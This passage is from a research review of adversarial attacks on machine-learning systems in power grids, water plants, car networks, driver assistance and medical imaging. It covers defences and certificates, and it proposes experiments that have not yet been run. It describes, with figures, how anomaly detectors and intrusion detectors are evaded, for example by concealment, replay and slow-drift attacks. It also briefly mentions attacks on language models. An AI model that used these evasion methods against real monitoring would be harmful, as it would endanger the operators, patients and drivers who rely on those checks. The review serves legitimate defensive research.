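Chen and colleagues then simulated the effect on a grid with seven generators. The operator chose which generators to run from the day-ahead forecast, with a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. For a forecast of 8,000 MW, that reserve is 240 MW, but the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. Over 70 days, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 days with the substitute attack and 22 days with the query attack. On at least 60 days, the running generators couldn't increase or reduce their output fast enough. The results don't include failure counts for the same days without an attack, so some of these failures might have happened anyway.

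Raising the forecast instead made the operator run unnecessary generators. On some days, this added four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. That seems to be the increase for the whole day, which would make it about a fifth of a normal day's cost.

The simulation omitted transmission lines and did not let the operator start more generators as the day went on. Real operators would have more chances to recover. They could also compare the temperatures with a second weather service, which this attacker did not control.

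### Hiding an attack on a water system

Li and colleagues also tested *ConAML* on data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research. The detector was 97.2% accurate before the attack. A black-box attacker who controlled two, five or seven flow meters reduced detection to between 1% and 2%. However, the "anomalies" were normal readings with random noise added, so the test doesn't show that the method could hide a real attack on the plant.

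Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tried to hide actual changes to pumps and valves. Their target was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. After training on normal operation, it reproduces normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. It raises an alarm when the average squared error over n sensors is too high:

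(1/n) × sum over i of (reading i − reconstruction i)² > threshold

If two sensors have errors of 1 and 3, the average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The attacker has to bring this figure below the threshold while the physical attack continues.

Erba and colleagues compared three ways to do this:

- Replay old readings from a normal day.
- With full access to the detector, repeatedly adjust whichever reading has the largest error.
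- Without access to the detector, train another autoencoder on normal readings and use it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

The experiments used BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors and 14 attacks, and WADI, a physical testbed in Singapore with 82 sensors in use and 15 attacks. The table shows the share of attack time that the detector recognised.

| Data and sensors controlled | No concealment | Replay | Full access | Attacker's autoencoder |
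|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| BATADAL, one controller's sensors | 60% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| WADI, all 82 | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI, one controller's sensors | 68% | 64% | 12% | 36% |

Replaying old sensor readings works well when the attacker controls all the readings. With partial control, the old readings can conflict with current ones from the other sensors. Even so, in the BATADAL dataset, replaying one controller's sensors reduced detection almost as much as the two new methods did. Erba and colleagues' conclusion that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings is therefore too general.

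On WADI, a fully informed attacker reduced detection from 68% to 12% by changing only 4 of the 82 sensors. An attacker who controlled all the sensors but had no access to the detector reduced it to 24% using only 16 hours of normal readings.

The team also ran the detector live on the testbed and repeated five attacks. It detected four of them without concealment and none with it. The concealment method was fast enough to work live, since it takes about 5 milliseconds and the readings arrived every 10 seconds. But the attacker controlled all the sensors in this test, and the researchers simulated the false readings instead of breaking into the plant's network to send them.

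False data can look normal to a neural network and still violate physical laws. When Li and colleagues tried the autoencoder method on their simulated grid, the learned detector caught none of the false data, but the older residual check would have removed over 90% of it because it violated the physical balances.

### False alarms and missed attacks inside a car

A car's components exchange messages, called frames, over a controller area network (CAN). A frame has an identifier and up to eight bytes of data, but no proof of who sent it. A device that gains access to the network can therefore send false commands, and researchers have trained intrusion detectors to find these commands.

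Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, attacked five intrusion detectors using 3.5 hours of traffic from a real car on a test stand. They changed each data byte, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most 5, and left the identifier and length alone so that the frame stayed valid. They created the attacks with full access to one detector, a neural network, and then tried the same attacks on the other four, which use decision trees.

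Altered normal frames caused few false alarms. The highest rate was 1.8%, for the neural network on one set of recordings where it had previously raised none. Hossain and Moriano call the detectors robust in this respect, but frames arrive quickly, and at 1,000 frames a second a 1.8% rate would mean 18 false alarms a second.

Missed attacks were much more common. The table shows the share of malicious frames missed before and after the strongest PGD attack. The "before" figures are the reported misses divided by the number of malicious frames of each type. The "after" figures cover only the frames that the team altered, so the comparison is approximate.

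| Detector | False speed reading | Reverse lights on | Reverse lights off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 3%, 45% | 2%, 95% | 43%, 95% |
| Random forest | 3%, 53% | 2%, 93% | 44%, nearly 100% |
| Extra trees | 3%, 19% | 2%, 50% | 43%, nearly 100% |
| XGBoost | 3%, 50% | 2%, 93% | 43%, 99% |
| Neural network | 25%, 21% | 11%, 46% | 63%, 86% |

The paper's conclusion that such attacks can completely defeat the neural network is misleading. The 100% miss rate comes from six altered frames in a false engine-temperature attack, and the network had already missed all 88 original frames of that attack. In the table, the neural network's miss rate rose less than those of most tree-based detectors, though it started higher. After the attack, the extra trees detector was best or nearly best in two of the three comparisons but failed almost completely in the third.

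A frame that the detector misses might also be harmless. Hossain and Moriano do not claim that an altered frame still has its original effect on the car. Changing a speed value by 5 may matter little to an attacker, but the same change to a byte that switches a light could cancel the command. They did not test the frames on a vehicle or try any defences.

### Which defences faced an informed attacker?

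Adversarial training needs examples of attacks, so Erba and colleagues argue that it does not apply to their detectors, which learn only from normal operation. A plant could train a detector on simulated attacks, but this would mainly prepare it for attacks the plant's engineers had thought of. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) proposes adversarial training for forecasters, which do have correct answers to learn from.

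Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested adversarial training and randomised smoothing on a detector that combines network traffic with electrical measurements. Attacks adapted to the detector reduced its average F1 score to 0.67, and a stronger version reduced it to 0.34. The defences recovered part of the loss. Hoque and colleagues describe these attacks as infeasible on a real grid because they directly alter the detector's calculated inputs. It is unclear from the summary of results whether the attacker redesigned the attacks to defeat the two defences.

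Their study also shows that randomly shuffling the data can make a detector look better than it is. Before any attack, the F1 score was 0.96 with shuffled data but 0.88 when the detector was trained on earlier data and tested on later data. Hossain and Moriano also shuffled their car data, so the accuracy they report before the attack may be too high.

Another defence places the readings at a random position in a longer list before the neural network receives them. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (2021) gives the ideal detection rate as

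1 − 1/(P − m + 1)

where m is the number of readings and P is the length of the list. With 46 readings in a list of 55, there are ten possible positions, so the rate is 90%. Riva and Li (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, report that this kind of padding hardly affects normal performance. But the formula assumes that a perturbation works in only one position. An attacker who knows about the padding could look for one that works in most of them.

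Attackers who know enough about a system can evade some physics-based checks. The residual check fails completely against an attacker who knows H and controls the right sensors, as the algebra above shows. Hoque and colleagues tested two additional checks on simulated grids. The first predicts the next state from the recent trend and flags departures from that prediction. An attacker can defeat it by changing the readings so slowly that the false change becomes part of the trend, as with the slowly filling tank. The second learns which combinations of values normally occur together, so a slow change doesn't help the attacker in the same way.

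On a grid with 118 junctions, the second check detected every attack that moved a voltage angle by at least 0.05 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected 48% of attacks, compared with 14% for the trend check. These slow attacks exploit the trend check's weakness. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that false data designed to follow the normal combinations can get past the second check, so it could perform much worse against an attacker who knows about it.

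A detector also needs to receive the data that the attacker changes. In real substation traffic, a detector that used information about the messages but not the values inside them caught 87% to 98% of attacks that disrupted the pattern of communication, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values. A better model would not solve this, because the changed values are missing from its input.

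Protecting sensors reduces what an attacker can change, even if the attacker knows which ones are protected. In the linear grid model, the false data Hc must be zero at every protected meter. If those meters are enough to determine the whole state, the only solution is c = 0, and the only false data that can pass the residual check are changes small enough to look like noise. This requires at least as many protected meters as unknowns. Hoque and colleagues' more realistic model of a 14-junction grid had 27 unknowns and 72 measurements, so protecting a well-chosen minority of the measurements might be enough.

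Which sensors a plant protects matters more than how many. On WADI, protecting the other 78 sensors would not have stopped the attacker who changed four. Protection also has to start at the sensor, because a signature added by a plant controller is useless if the attacker has taken over that controller. Erba and colleagues point out that many industrial devices are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption, so plants would have to replace or supplement them.

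## How the cases compare, and which defences hold

The eight groups of experiments differ in what an attacker needs, and even more in what the researchers measured. The table shows the usual pattern in each group.

| Group | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Type of test | Outcome measured | Defences tried | Adaptive attack tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | Sticker, poster or light near the road | Full access to a substitute model | Physical, including production cars | Model's output, car's display; driving only in simulation | Patch removal, image cleaning, retraining | Partly |
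| Distance sensors | Laser, light or object near the car | None to full | Mostly recorded or simulated scenes, some hardware | Model's output, some simulated driving | Empty-space checks, sensor fusion, discarding odd exposures | A later attack beat the empty-space checks |
| Traffic signals and forecasts | Vehicle transmitter or road-sensor data | Little for signals, more for forecasts | Digital | Simulated delay, forecast error | Longer planning, adversarial training | A different false report beat longer planning |
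| Medical images | Stored file or hospital network | Full, or a similar model | Digital | Model's output, radiologists' judgement | Detectors, training for radiologists | Yes, and it beat the detectors |
| Heart signals, wearables, insulin | Recording, sensor or wire | Mostly full | Mostly digital, one wired trial on a volunteer | Model's output, specialists' judgement | Several networks, adversarial training, medical rules | Partly |
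| Language models | Text in view, in a file, in the prompt or in training data | Often only the task or prompt | Mostly digital, one small robotic car | Model's answer, one simulated flight | Warnings, second model, paraphrasing, fact-checking | Yes, against paraphrasing |
| Public cameras | Printed clothing or patch in view | Mostly full | Physical and digital | Model's output | Adversarial training and random blanking, for crowd counts | None reported |
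| Power, water and in-car networks | Readings or messages on the network | Past readings to full | Digital, one live testbed | Detector's output, simulated power cuts | Adversarial training, smoothing, physical checks | Yes, against some physical checks |

Road signs and public cameras had the most physical tests, but these mostly measured a model's output. The experiments that measured harm to a whole service, such as traffic delays or power cuts, were simulations. Evidence that an attack is physically possible and evidence that it would have serious consequences therefore come largely from different experiments.

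An attacker who wants to hide a sign from a car has to keep fooling the car as it approaches, because it captures many images of the sign from changing distances. A diagnostic model may receive only one scan, so an attacker who edits that scan has to fool the model just once.

The time available for checking also differs. A radiologist who doubts a scan can look at an earlier one or ask a colleague. A car at 50 mph travels 56 m in the 2.5 seconds a driver typically needs to react. Defences that need a person's judgement or a lot of computation are therefore more practical in hospitals than in vehicles.

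### From one error to a system failure

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that a small drop in a detector's precision under attack did not mean the risk to driving was mild.

Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a way to work out which errors matter. They describe a self-driving car as a set of states, such as lane keeping, decelerating, parking and stopped. In each state, the car uses certain models to choose an action, which may move it to another state. The attacker wants the car to reach a target state but has only a limited chance of controlling each action.

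Suppose the attacker has a 0.6 chance of making a car slow down and then a 0.5 chance of making the slowing car stop. If both steps must succeed at the first attempt, the chance of stopping the car is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Another route might have a harder first step. If the attacker has a 0.4 chance of making the car begin to park, and then a 0.9 chance of making it stop, the overall chance of success is 0.36. The best attack on a car in its lane therefore depends partly on models that the car will use only later. Choi and colleagues make the same point, although they write, presumably by mistake, that the attacker prefers the route whose second step is less likely to succeed.

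Repeated attempts help the attacker. With two independent attempts at each step of the first route, the chances rise to 0.84 and 0.75, and the total to 0.63. When an attempt fails, the model assumes that the car does whatever it would normally have done:

chance of moving to a state = α × (1 if the attacker's action leads there, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (normal chance of moving there)

Here α is the attacker's chance of controlling the action. Choi and colleagues then calculate the attacker's best action in every state, favouring actions that reach the target sooner.

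The paper is a work in progress. Its probabilities are assumed, and it treats each attack as either working as intended or having no effect, although a real attack might cause some other action. The attacker must also know all the car's states, and some end-to-end driving systems may not have explicit states.

The paper leaves defences to future work, but one possible defence is to require a separate sensor to confirm the obstacle before the car stops. If the attacker had a 0.1 chance of fooling that sensor, the original probability of 0.3 would fall to 0.03. This works only if fooling the camera does not also fool the second sensor.

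### Cleaning images and retraining models

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested defences for detecting stop signs and for estimating the distance to the car ahead. For distance, they used OpenPilot's model and altered the pixels of the car ahead in recorded video.

The table shows the average error under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Auto-PGD was the strongest attack on the distance estimates. A positive error means the car ahead seems farther away than it is.

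| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Extra time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | None |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | About 20 ms |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | About 20 ms |
| Random changes, such as resizing | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | About 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | None |
| Repair with a diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 1–2 seconds |

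Adversarial training gave the best combination of accuracy and speed. The diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in steps, did slightly better at close range, but a car at 50 mph would travel 22 to 45 m while the model repaired one frame. Random changes made a distant car seem about 21 m too close on average, which could cause needless braking. Positive and negative errors can cancel in these averages, so some individual errors may be much larger.

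Chen and colleagues warn that adversarial training made the model inaccurate at long range, and cite an average error of −43 m. That figure comes only from frames with random noise. Under the three deliberate attacks, the long-range error was below 1.5 m. The −43 m figure may be a mistake, but if it is correct, the error from noise could matter more than the attacks, because cameras often produce noisy pictures in poor light.

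Retraining a detector on one attack sometimes made it more vulnerable to another. A stop-sign detector trained on RP2 stickers had an overall detection accuracy of 41% under FGSM, compared with 73% for the original detector. The stop-sign results under Auto-PGD are less informative, because the undefended detector found 89% of the signs under that attack but only 63% with random noise. Auto-PGD searches for the most harmful change, so it should do at least as much damage as random noise of the same size. Either the noise was stronger or the search worked badly.

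The researchers do not report redesigning the attacks for the defended models. This is a particular concern for image cleaning, because some defences only hide the gradient that the attacker would follow. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got past seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted that year. Random resizing and coarser brightness levels can hide gradients, so an attacker who adapts to them might do much better.

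### Emergency brakes and drivers

A car can have other protection when its perception model fails. Another study from the same university, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), tested what happens after an attack has fooled the model. The researchers ran OpenPilot in a driving simulator at 50 mph and changed the model's outputs directly, by amounts based on earlier patch attacks.

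Every attacked run without protection ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents prevented, with 120 runs planned for each type of attack.

| Protection | False distance | False steering curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking, attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking, independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
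| Driver, command limits and independent braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| Neural network that takes over the controls | 33% | 40% | 23% |

Emergency braking uses the time to a collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. Suppose a car at 50 mph is 18 m behind one at 30 mph. They will collide in about 2.0 seconds, so the simulated system brakes fully, as it does whenever the time is below 2.3 seconds. If the attack adds 38 m to the distance, the calculated time rises to 6.3 seconds and the system does not brake, because its first stage starts at 5.9 seconds.

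The same braking rule prevented every accident when it used independent data, but only 19% when it used the attacked data. This is strong evidence for a separate sensor, provided the attacker cannot reach it too. It helped much less against false steering, where the driver's reaction time mattered more. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 78% of those accidents, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%.

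Protections can also interfere with each other. When the attack affected both distance and steering, the driver alone did better than the driver with emergency braking. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the brakes overriding the driver. That can't be the whole explanation, because a driver with OpenPilot's limits on acceleration and braking but no emergency braking prevented just 38% of accidents.

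The neural network performed poorly even though it received unaltered data. Under false distance readings, it avoided nearly all rear-end collisions, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside in 66% of runs. OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, so the attacks may not have caused every accident. The simulated driver always watched the road and followed fixed rules, but real drivers may not.

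Delay can cause a failure even when the model is right. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small robotic car that sent images to a server and received driving commands. When the images were altered with PGD, the share of objects that the server's detector found fell from 68% to 15%. In separate tests with unaltered images and a slowed connection, the car stopped at all three stop signs with a delay of 100 milliseconds, but at none with 150.

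The car also missed signs when the network lost 2% of its data. At 0.5%, the paper's text and table are inconsistent. Al Islam and El-Wakeel conclude that image and network attacks make each other worse, but they give no results for the two together and test no defence. Their delay results still matter for defences, because the time a defence takes adds to the delay. Twenty milliseconds of image processing might be acceptable for this car, but a one-second repair would not be.

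### What a certificate guarantees

A test can show only that particular attacks failed, whereas a certificate covers every attack within its limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact limit for randomised smoothing:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each copy of the image, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most frequent and second most frequent answers. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. No perturbation with an ℓ2 size below R can change the answer.

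Suppose σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is flat and the perturbation moves the image straight towards it. Since 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image must be 1.28 standard deviations, or about 0.64, from that boundary.

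A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, each value can change by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.4 of a grey level out of 255. This certificate would not cover even the attack on medical images that changed each pixel by at most one level, if that attack changed every pixel by a full level.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, using a model that was 67% accurate without an attack. At a radius of 3, they certified only 12%, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%. More noise can allow a larger radius but also makes the image harder to recognise.

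The guarantee is also statistical, because the model has to estimate p_A from a sample. *LipNeXt* (2026) says the rate of wrong certificates is usually below 0.1%, which it calls unacceptable where guarantees must be absolute. For most uses, the images that get no certificate are a bigger problem.

*LipNeXt* also notes that each certificate needs thousands to tens of thousands of model runs. At one millisecond per run, 10,000 runs take ten seconds, which may be acceptable for a medical scan but not for a moving car. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports speeding up certification by up to 494 times on small devices. *RRISE* (2026) replaces the repeated runs with a single run of another model. Both could make smoothing more practical in vehicles, but neither extends a guarantee for tiny perturbations to changes as large as a sticker.

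For stickers, a patch certificate is more useful. It allows any change at all, but only within a small area. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, describe a defence that works in two rounds:

1. Cover a different part of the image each time, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the model gives the same answer every time, accept it.
2. If the answers differ, take each minority answer and add a second mask to the image that produced it, in every position. Accept the answer if it never changes. If no minority answer passes, use the majority answer.

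If the first mask hid the patch, adding a second mask should not change the answer, because the rest of the image is clean. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide it and probably change the answer.

PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unattacked ImageNet pictures correctly. For 62.1% of pictures, its answer was provably correct under any square patch covering 2% of the image, even if the attacker knew the defence. Changing every pixel value in such a patch by half the brightness range gives a change with an ℓ2 size of about 27, more than 40 times the 0.64 in the smoothing example.

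The proof holds only if the patch is no larger than the defender assumed. Several stickers, or one that covers much of a cropped road sign, would need a different certificate. Neither method would protect against tumours forged in a scan, because a model that reports them is correctly describing the image it was given.

### Comparing defences by their evidence

Among defences for a whole system, independent measurements and protected data have the strongest evidence. The braking experiment tested the same rule with and without attacked data. In the linear power-grid model, an attacker cannot hide a false state if enough meters are protected. These defences work no matter how the attacker designs the false data, but they fail if the attacker reaches the protected source.

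Adversarial training is the best-supported general way to strengthen a model, because it has remained partly effective against informed attackers. However, it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs in some tasks, and the drop was sharp for reading 12-channel heart recordings. Certificates give firmer guarantees, but only for some inputs and for limited changes to them.

Detectors and input cleaning have a weaker record. Adaptive attacks defeated several detectors for medical images and the paraphrasing defence for Llama 3.3. These defences may still stop less informed attackers, so their value depends on who is likely to attack.

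### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found no incidents involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They also examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these pages were unlike its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks that had been known for decades.

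Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that works for the least money and effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both teams relied only on their expertise. Of the 88 research papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

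Other work supports their doubts. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot obtain the gradients of a working intrusion detector. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on cloud image services worked less well than published success rates suggest. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that attacks on machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents. But such attacks do happen, and interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence of semi-automated fraud.

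The phishing evidence covers only pages on which the detector had low confidence, so it could miss well-designed adversarial examples that the detector misclassifies with high confidence. The incident database can include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their claim.

Defenders can reply that a gradient is only one way to find a weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. Gradients help defenders find the worst case quickly, even if attackers find it by other means. Some attackers can also compute gradients directly, since OpenPilot's software is public.

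The experiments on physical systems support part of each argument. Reporting the longest possible queue, replaying old water readings and holding up a written sign all worked without gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues may therefore be right about how most attackers work, but that doesn't make these systems safe. Findings about phishing also don't transfer well to sabotage, because a criminal who sends thousands of fake pages needs each one to take little effort, while someone trying to black out a city might spend months on a single attack.

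Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. That is a reasonable way to set priorities if developers still test against informed attackers and report those results separately. An independent distance sensor is worth adding early because it can expose a false reading whether the attacker calculated it or guessed it.

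## Experiments that have not been run

Few researchers have traced an attack on real equipment from a false input to a harmed person or a disrupted service. Some of the missing experiments would be too dangerous to run on a public road or in a hospital ward, but others need only a laboratory and a manufacturer's cooperation. Companies may also have run some of these tests without publishing the results.

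### Several sensors on a moving car

We found no published test of a coordinated attack on several sensors of a moving production car. Khan, Islam and Hasan list one study, by Zhu and colleagues, in which physical objects interfered with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar at once. Zhu and colleagues ran some tests in real conditions, but they assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the models, which would rarely be true for a car on sale.

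*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested eight camera attacks and three radar attacks, but on recorded drives. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used real vehicles, but attacked only the LiDAR. Its lasers made three LiDAR-based positioning methods misjudge a vehicle's location by more than 4.2 m, which is wider than a typical lane.

Cost is one reason for the gap. Khan, Islam and Hasan point out that most academic laboratories can't afford a closed track, safety drivers and instrumented cars. Driving simulators are a poor substitute because they leave out details such as how a laser saturates a camera. Expertise is also split, since a team that can spoof a LiDAR may not know how to design an adversarial patch.

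A team with a test track would still have to choose an attack. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers and traced how errors pass from one part of a car's software to the next. They judge it still difficult to make a modern LiDAR detect a false object less than 5 m away. A moving false object farther away may work better. The tracker follows it, the prediction software extends its path until it crosses the car's, and the car brakes to avoid the predicted collision. Their analysis assumes separate modules for these tasks, so it may not apply to end-to-end driving models.

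An experiment could test whether coordinating attacks on a car's camera and radar makes a difference. It would use a production car with both sensors, on a closed track with a safety driver, under four conditions: no attack, the camera attack alone, the radar attack alone, and both together. Without the two single attacks, the team could not tell whether coordination had any effect, which is the weakness of Khan and Hasan's simulated phantoms. The team should record braking and steering as well as what the car displays.

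It should also repeat each condition many times. If an attack fails in all of n independent runs, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When an attack fails in every run, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 63% for three runs, as in the test of altered signs on four production cars. The limit is about 10% for 30 runs and 1% for 300. A few failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that a car is safe.

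### Long drives and slow damage

Khan, Islam and Hasan found no study of an attack that degrades a car's perception gradually. They suggest that malware could corrupt a LiDAR's calibration or a camera's image quality a little at a time.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) comes closer to a long attack. The attacker drives ahead of the victim and shows adversarial patches on a screen to lead the victim's car to a place the attacker has chosen. The main tests were in simulated traffic, and the physical test used a small robotic car that followed a vehicle with a phone on its back.

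We found no published test of attacks on a production car over long drives in varied weather. Such a test would be slow and expensive because researchers would have to wait for conditions such as fog, and the manufacturer may update the car's software before the test is finished.

A cheaper design would start with a few cars recording sensor data for a year without any attack, which would also show how often they brake unnecessarily in ordinary use. Researchers would add attacks to copies of the recordings, then repeat a sample of the attacks on a track in similar weather, because recorded data doesn't change when the car brakes.

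Researchers could test gradual damage by rotating the camera's recorded alignment by 0.1 degrees each week. Each rotation shifts the apparent position of an object 50 m away by only 9 cm, but after 20 weeks the error is about 1.7 m, or half a lane. The experiment would show whether the car's own checks raise an alarm before the error affects its driving.

### A learned controller at a real junction

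The components of a realistic traffic-signal test exist separately. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected four roadside radars, a learned control algorithm and a commercial signal controller at a real junction. Over 9.16 hours, the system returned a decision in 99.79% of its one-second cycles.

They set out to develop a defence that reconstructs traffic data once something else has flagged it as unreliable. They tested the reconstruction by deleting half the detector channels from an hour of real measurements, and tried deliberate attacks only in simulation. They timed the defence separately from the 9-hour run, so that run shows that the equipment works together but not that the defence would protect the junction. In some simulations the defence made traffic worse. With one conventional controller and strong random noise, it raised average travel time from 321 seconds to 335.

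In *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* (2022), Feng, Huang and colleagues sent false vehicle data over a real radio network at Mcity, a closed test site in Michigan, but the traffic was virtual. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) ran a learned signal controller on a physical chip with simulated traffic, and disturbed the chip's calculations but not the traffic data.

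No published test appears to have sent false reports to a learned controller connected to real signal hardware. *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, the project page for the 2018 attack on I-SIG, says that budget and ethical concerns ruled out recruiting hundreds of real vehicles for a test.

A laboratory test would avoid both problems. Researchers would connect a real signal cabinet and real radios to simulated traffic, and one radio would send false reports with valid signatures. The cabinet should contain the usual safety unit. Because this unit prevents conflicting directions from having a green light at the same time, as Feng and colleagues explain, the test should measure delay.

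The test should cover quiet and busy periods and several linked junctions. Saleh and colleagues found that 20 false vehicles per lane added 18 seconds to the average wait both when traffic was a fifth lighter than normal (from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds) and when it was a fifth heavier (from 8.3 to 26.3 seconds). The attack multiplied the wait by 7.1 in the lighter traffic and by 3.2 in the heavier traffic, so a reader given only these ratios would wrongly conclude that drivers lost more time in light traffic.

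The controller could then run at a live junction in shadow mode, receiving real data mixed with false reports while the existing program controlled the lights. This would show which decisions the attack changes, but not the resulting queues, because real drivers would never see the altered signals.

### Diagnostic products

We found no published test of adversarial images on a diagnostic product that hospitals can buy. *CoRPA* (2025) attacked seven leading models from a chest X-ray competition, but these were research models. The likely obstacle is access. Researchers can download a competition model, but a commercial product comes with a contract, and its manufacturer has little to gain from a published failure.

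An independent laboratory could test a sealed copy of the product on sale without the manufacturer having to reveal the model. For each patient, the laboratory would submit the original image, an adversarial version and a version with random noise of the same size. It would record the result a doctor would receive for each image, including any warning about image quality.

Radiologists who didn't know which images were altered would also have to confirm that the altered images still showed the signs of disease. This matters more with newer attacks that use image generators, such as those in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026). If the generator accidentally erased a tumour, a model that finds no tumour is correct. The paper recommends checking whether a model's prediction disagrees with clinical content that the attack preserved.

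### Altered scans in a working hospital

Mirsky and colleagues broke into a hospital's scanner network and separately showed forged scans to radiologists. We found no published test that combined the two by sending altered scans through a hospital's network to clinicians who then decided on treatment.

Testing clinicians with altered files from current patients would be unethical, but a hospital could load old cases with known outcomes into a separate copy of its image archive. Clinicians would use their normal software, read the patient's history and consult colleagues as usual. They would agree in advance to a study of several months that might include altered files, without knowing when these would appear.

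The altered scans should be rare, perhaps 20 in 2,000, because doctors who know that half the scans are fake will read them differently. Reading all 2,000 at five minutes each would take one doctor about 167 hours, which helps explain why earlier studies were small. The team would switch on digital signature checks for half the cases and record whether each doctor chose surgery, a biopsy, another scan or nothing.

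### Insulin on a laboratory scale

No published test was found of adversarial inputs on physical insulin equipment. The closest experiments are the simulated attacks on insulin safety monitors and the wired heart-signal trial on one volunteer. Ethics hardly explains this gap, because a bench test needs no patient:

1. Software simulates a patient and calculates the glucose level.
2. A device imitates the glucose sensor and sends the reading, with or without the attacker's change, to the real controller.
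3. The pump delivers insulin into a covered container on a precision scale.
4. The software converts the added weight into a dose, gives that dose to the simulated patient and calculates the next glucose level.

Standard insulin contains 100 units per millilitre, so one unit weighs about 10 milligrams. A pulse of 0.05 units weighs half a milligram, so evaporation could easily hide it. The experiment is delicate but would cost much less than one on a test track.

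Access will probably be an obstacle here too, because researchers need the manufacturer's help to imitate the sensor's messages. A commercial controller may also use ordinary formulas and have no learned model to attack. In that case, the team could add an experimental learned monitor and test whether an attack on it lets a harmful dose reach the scale. The main measure should be how long an attack keeps the simulated patient's glucose dangerously low or high, compared with an ordinary sensor fault of the same size.

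### From false traffic data to a late ambulance

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2023) cites an experiment in which Simon Weckert deceived a deployed navigation app with false information. Tests like this are rare, probably because they can break computer-misuse laws and delay drivers who never agreed to take part. An operator could avoid both problems by running a copy of its service in which false reports reach only volunteers' accounts.

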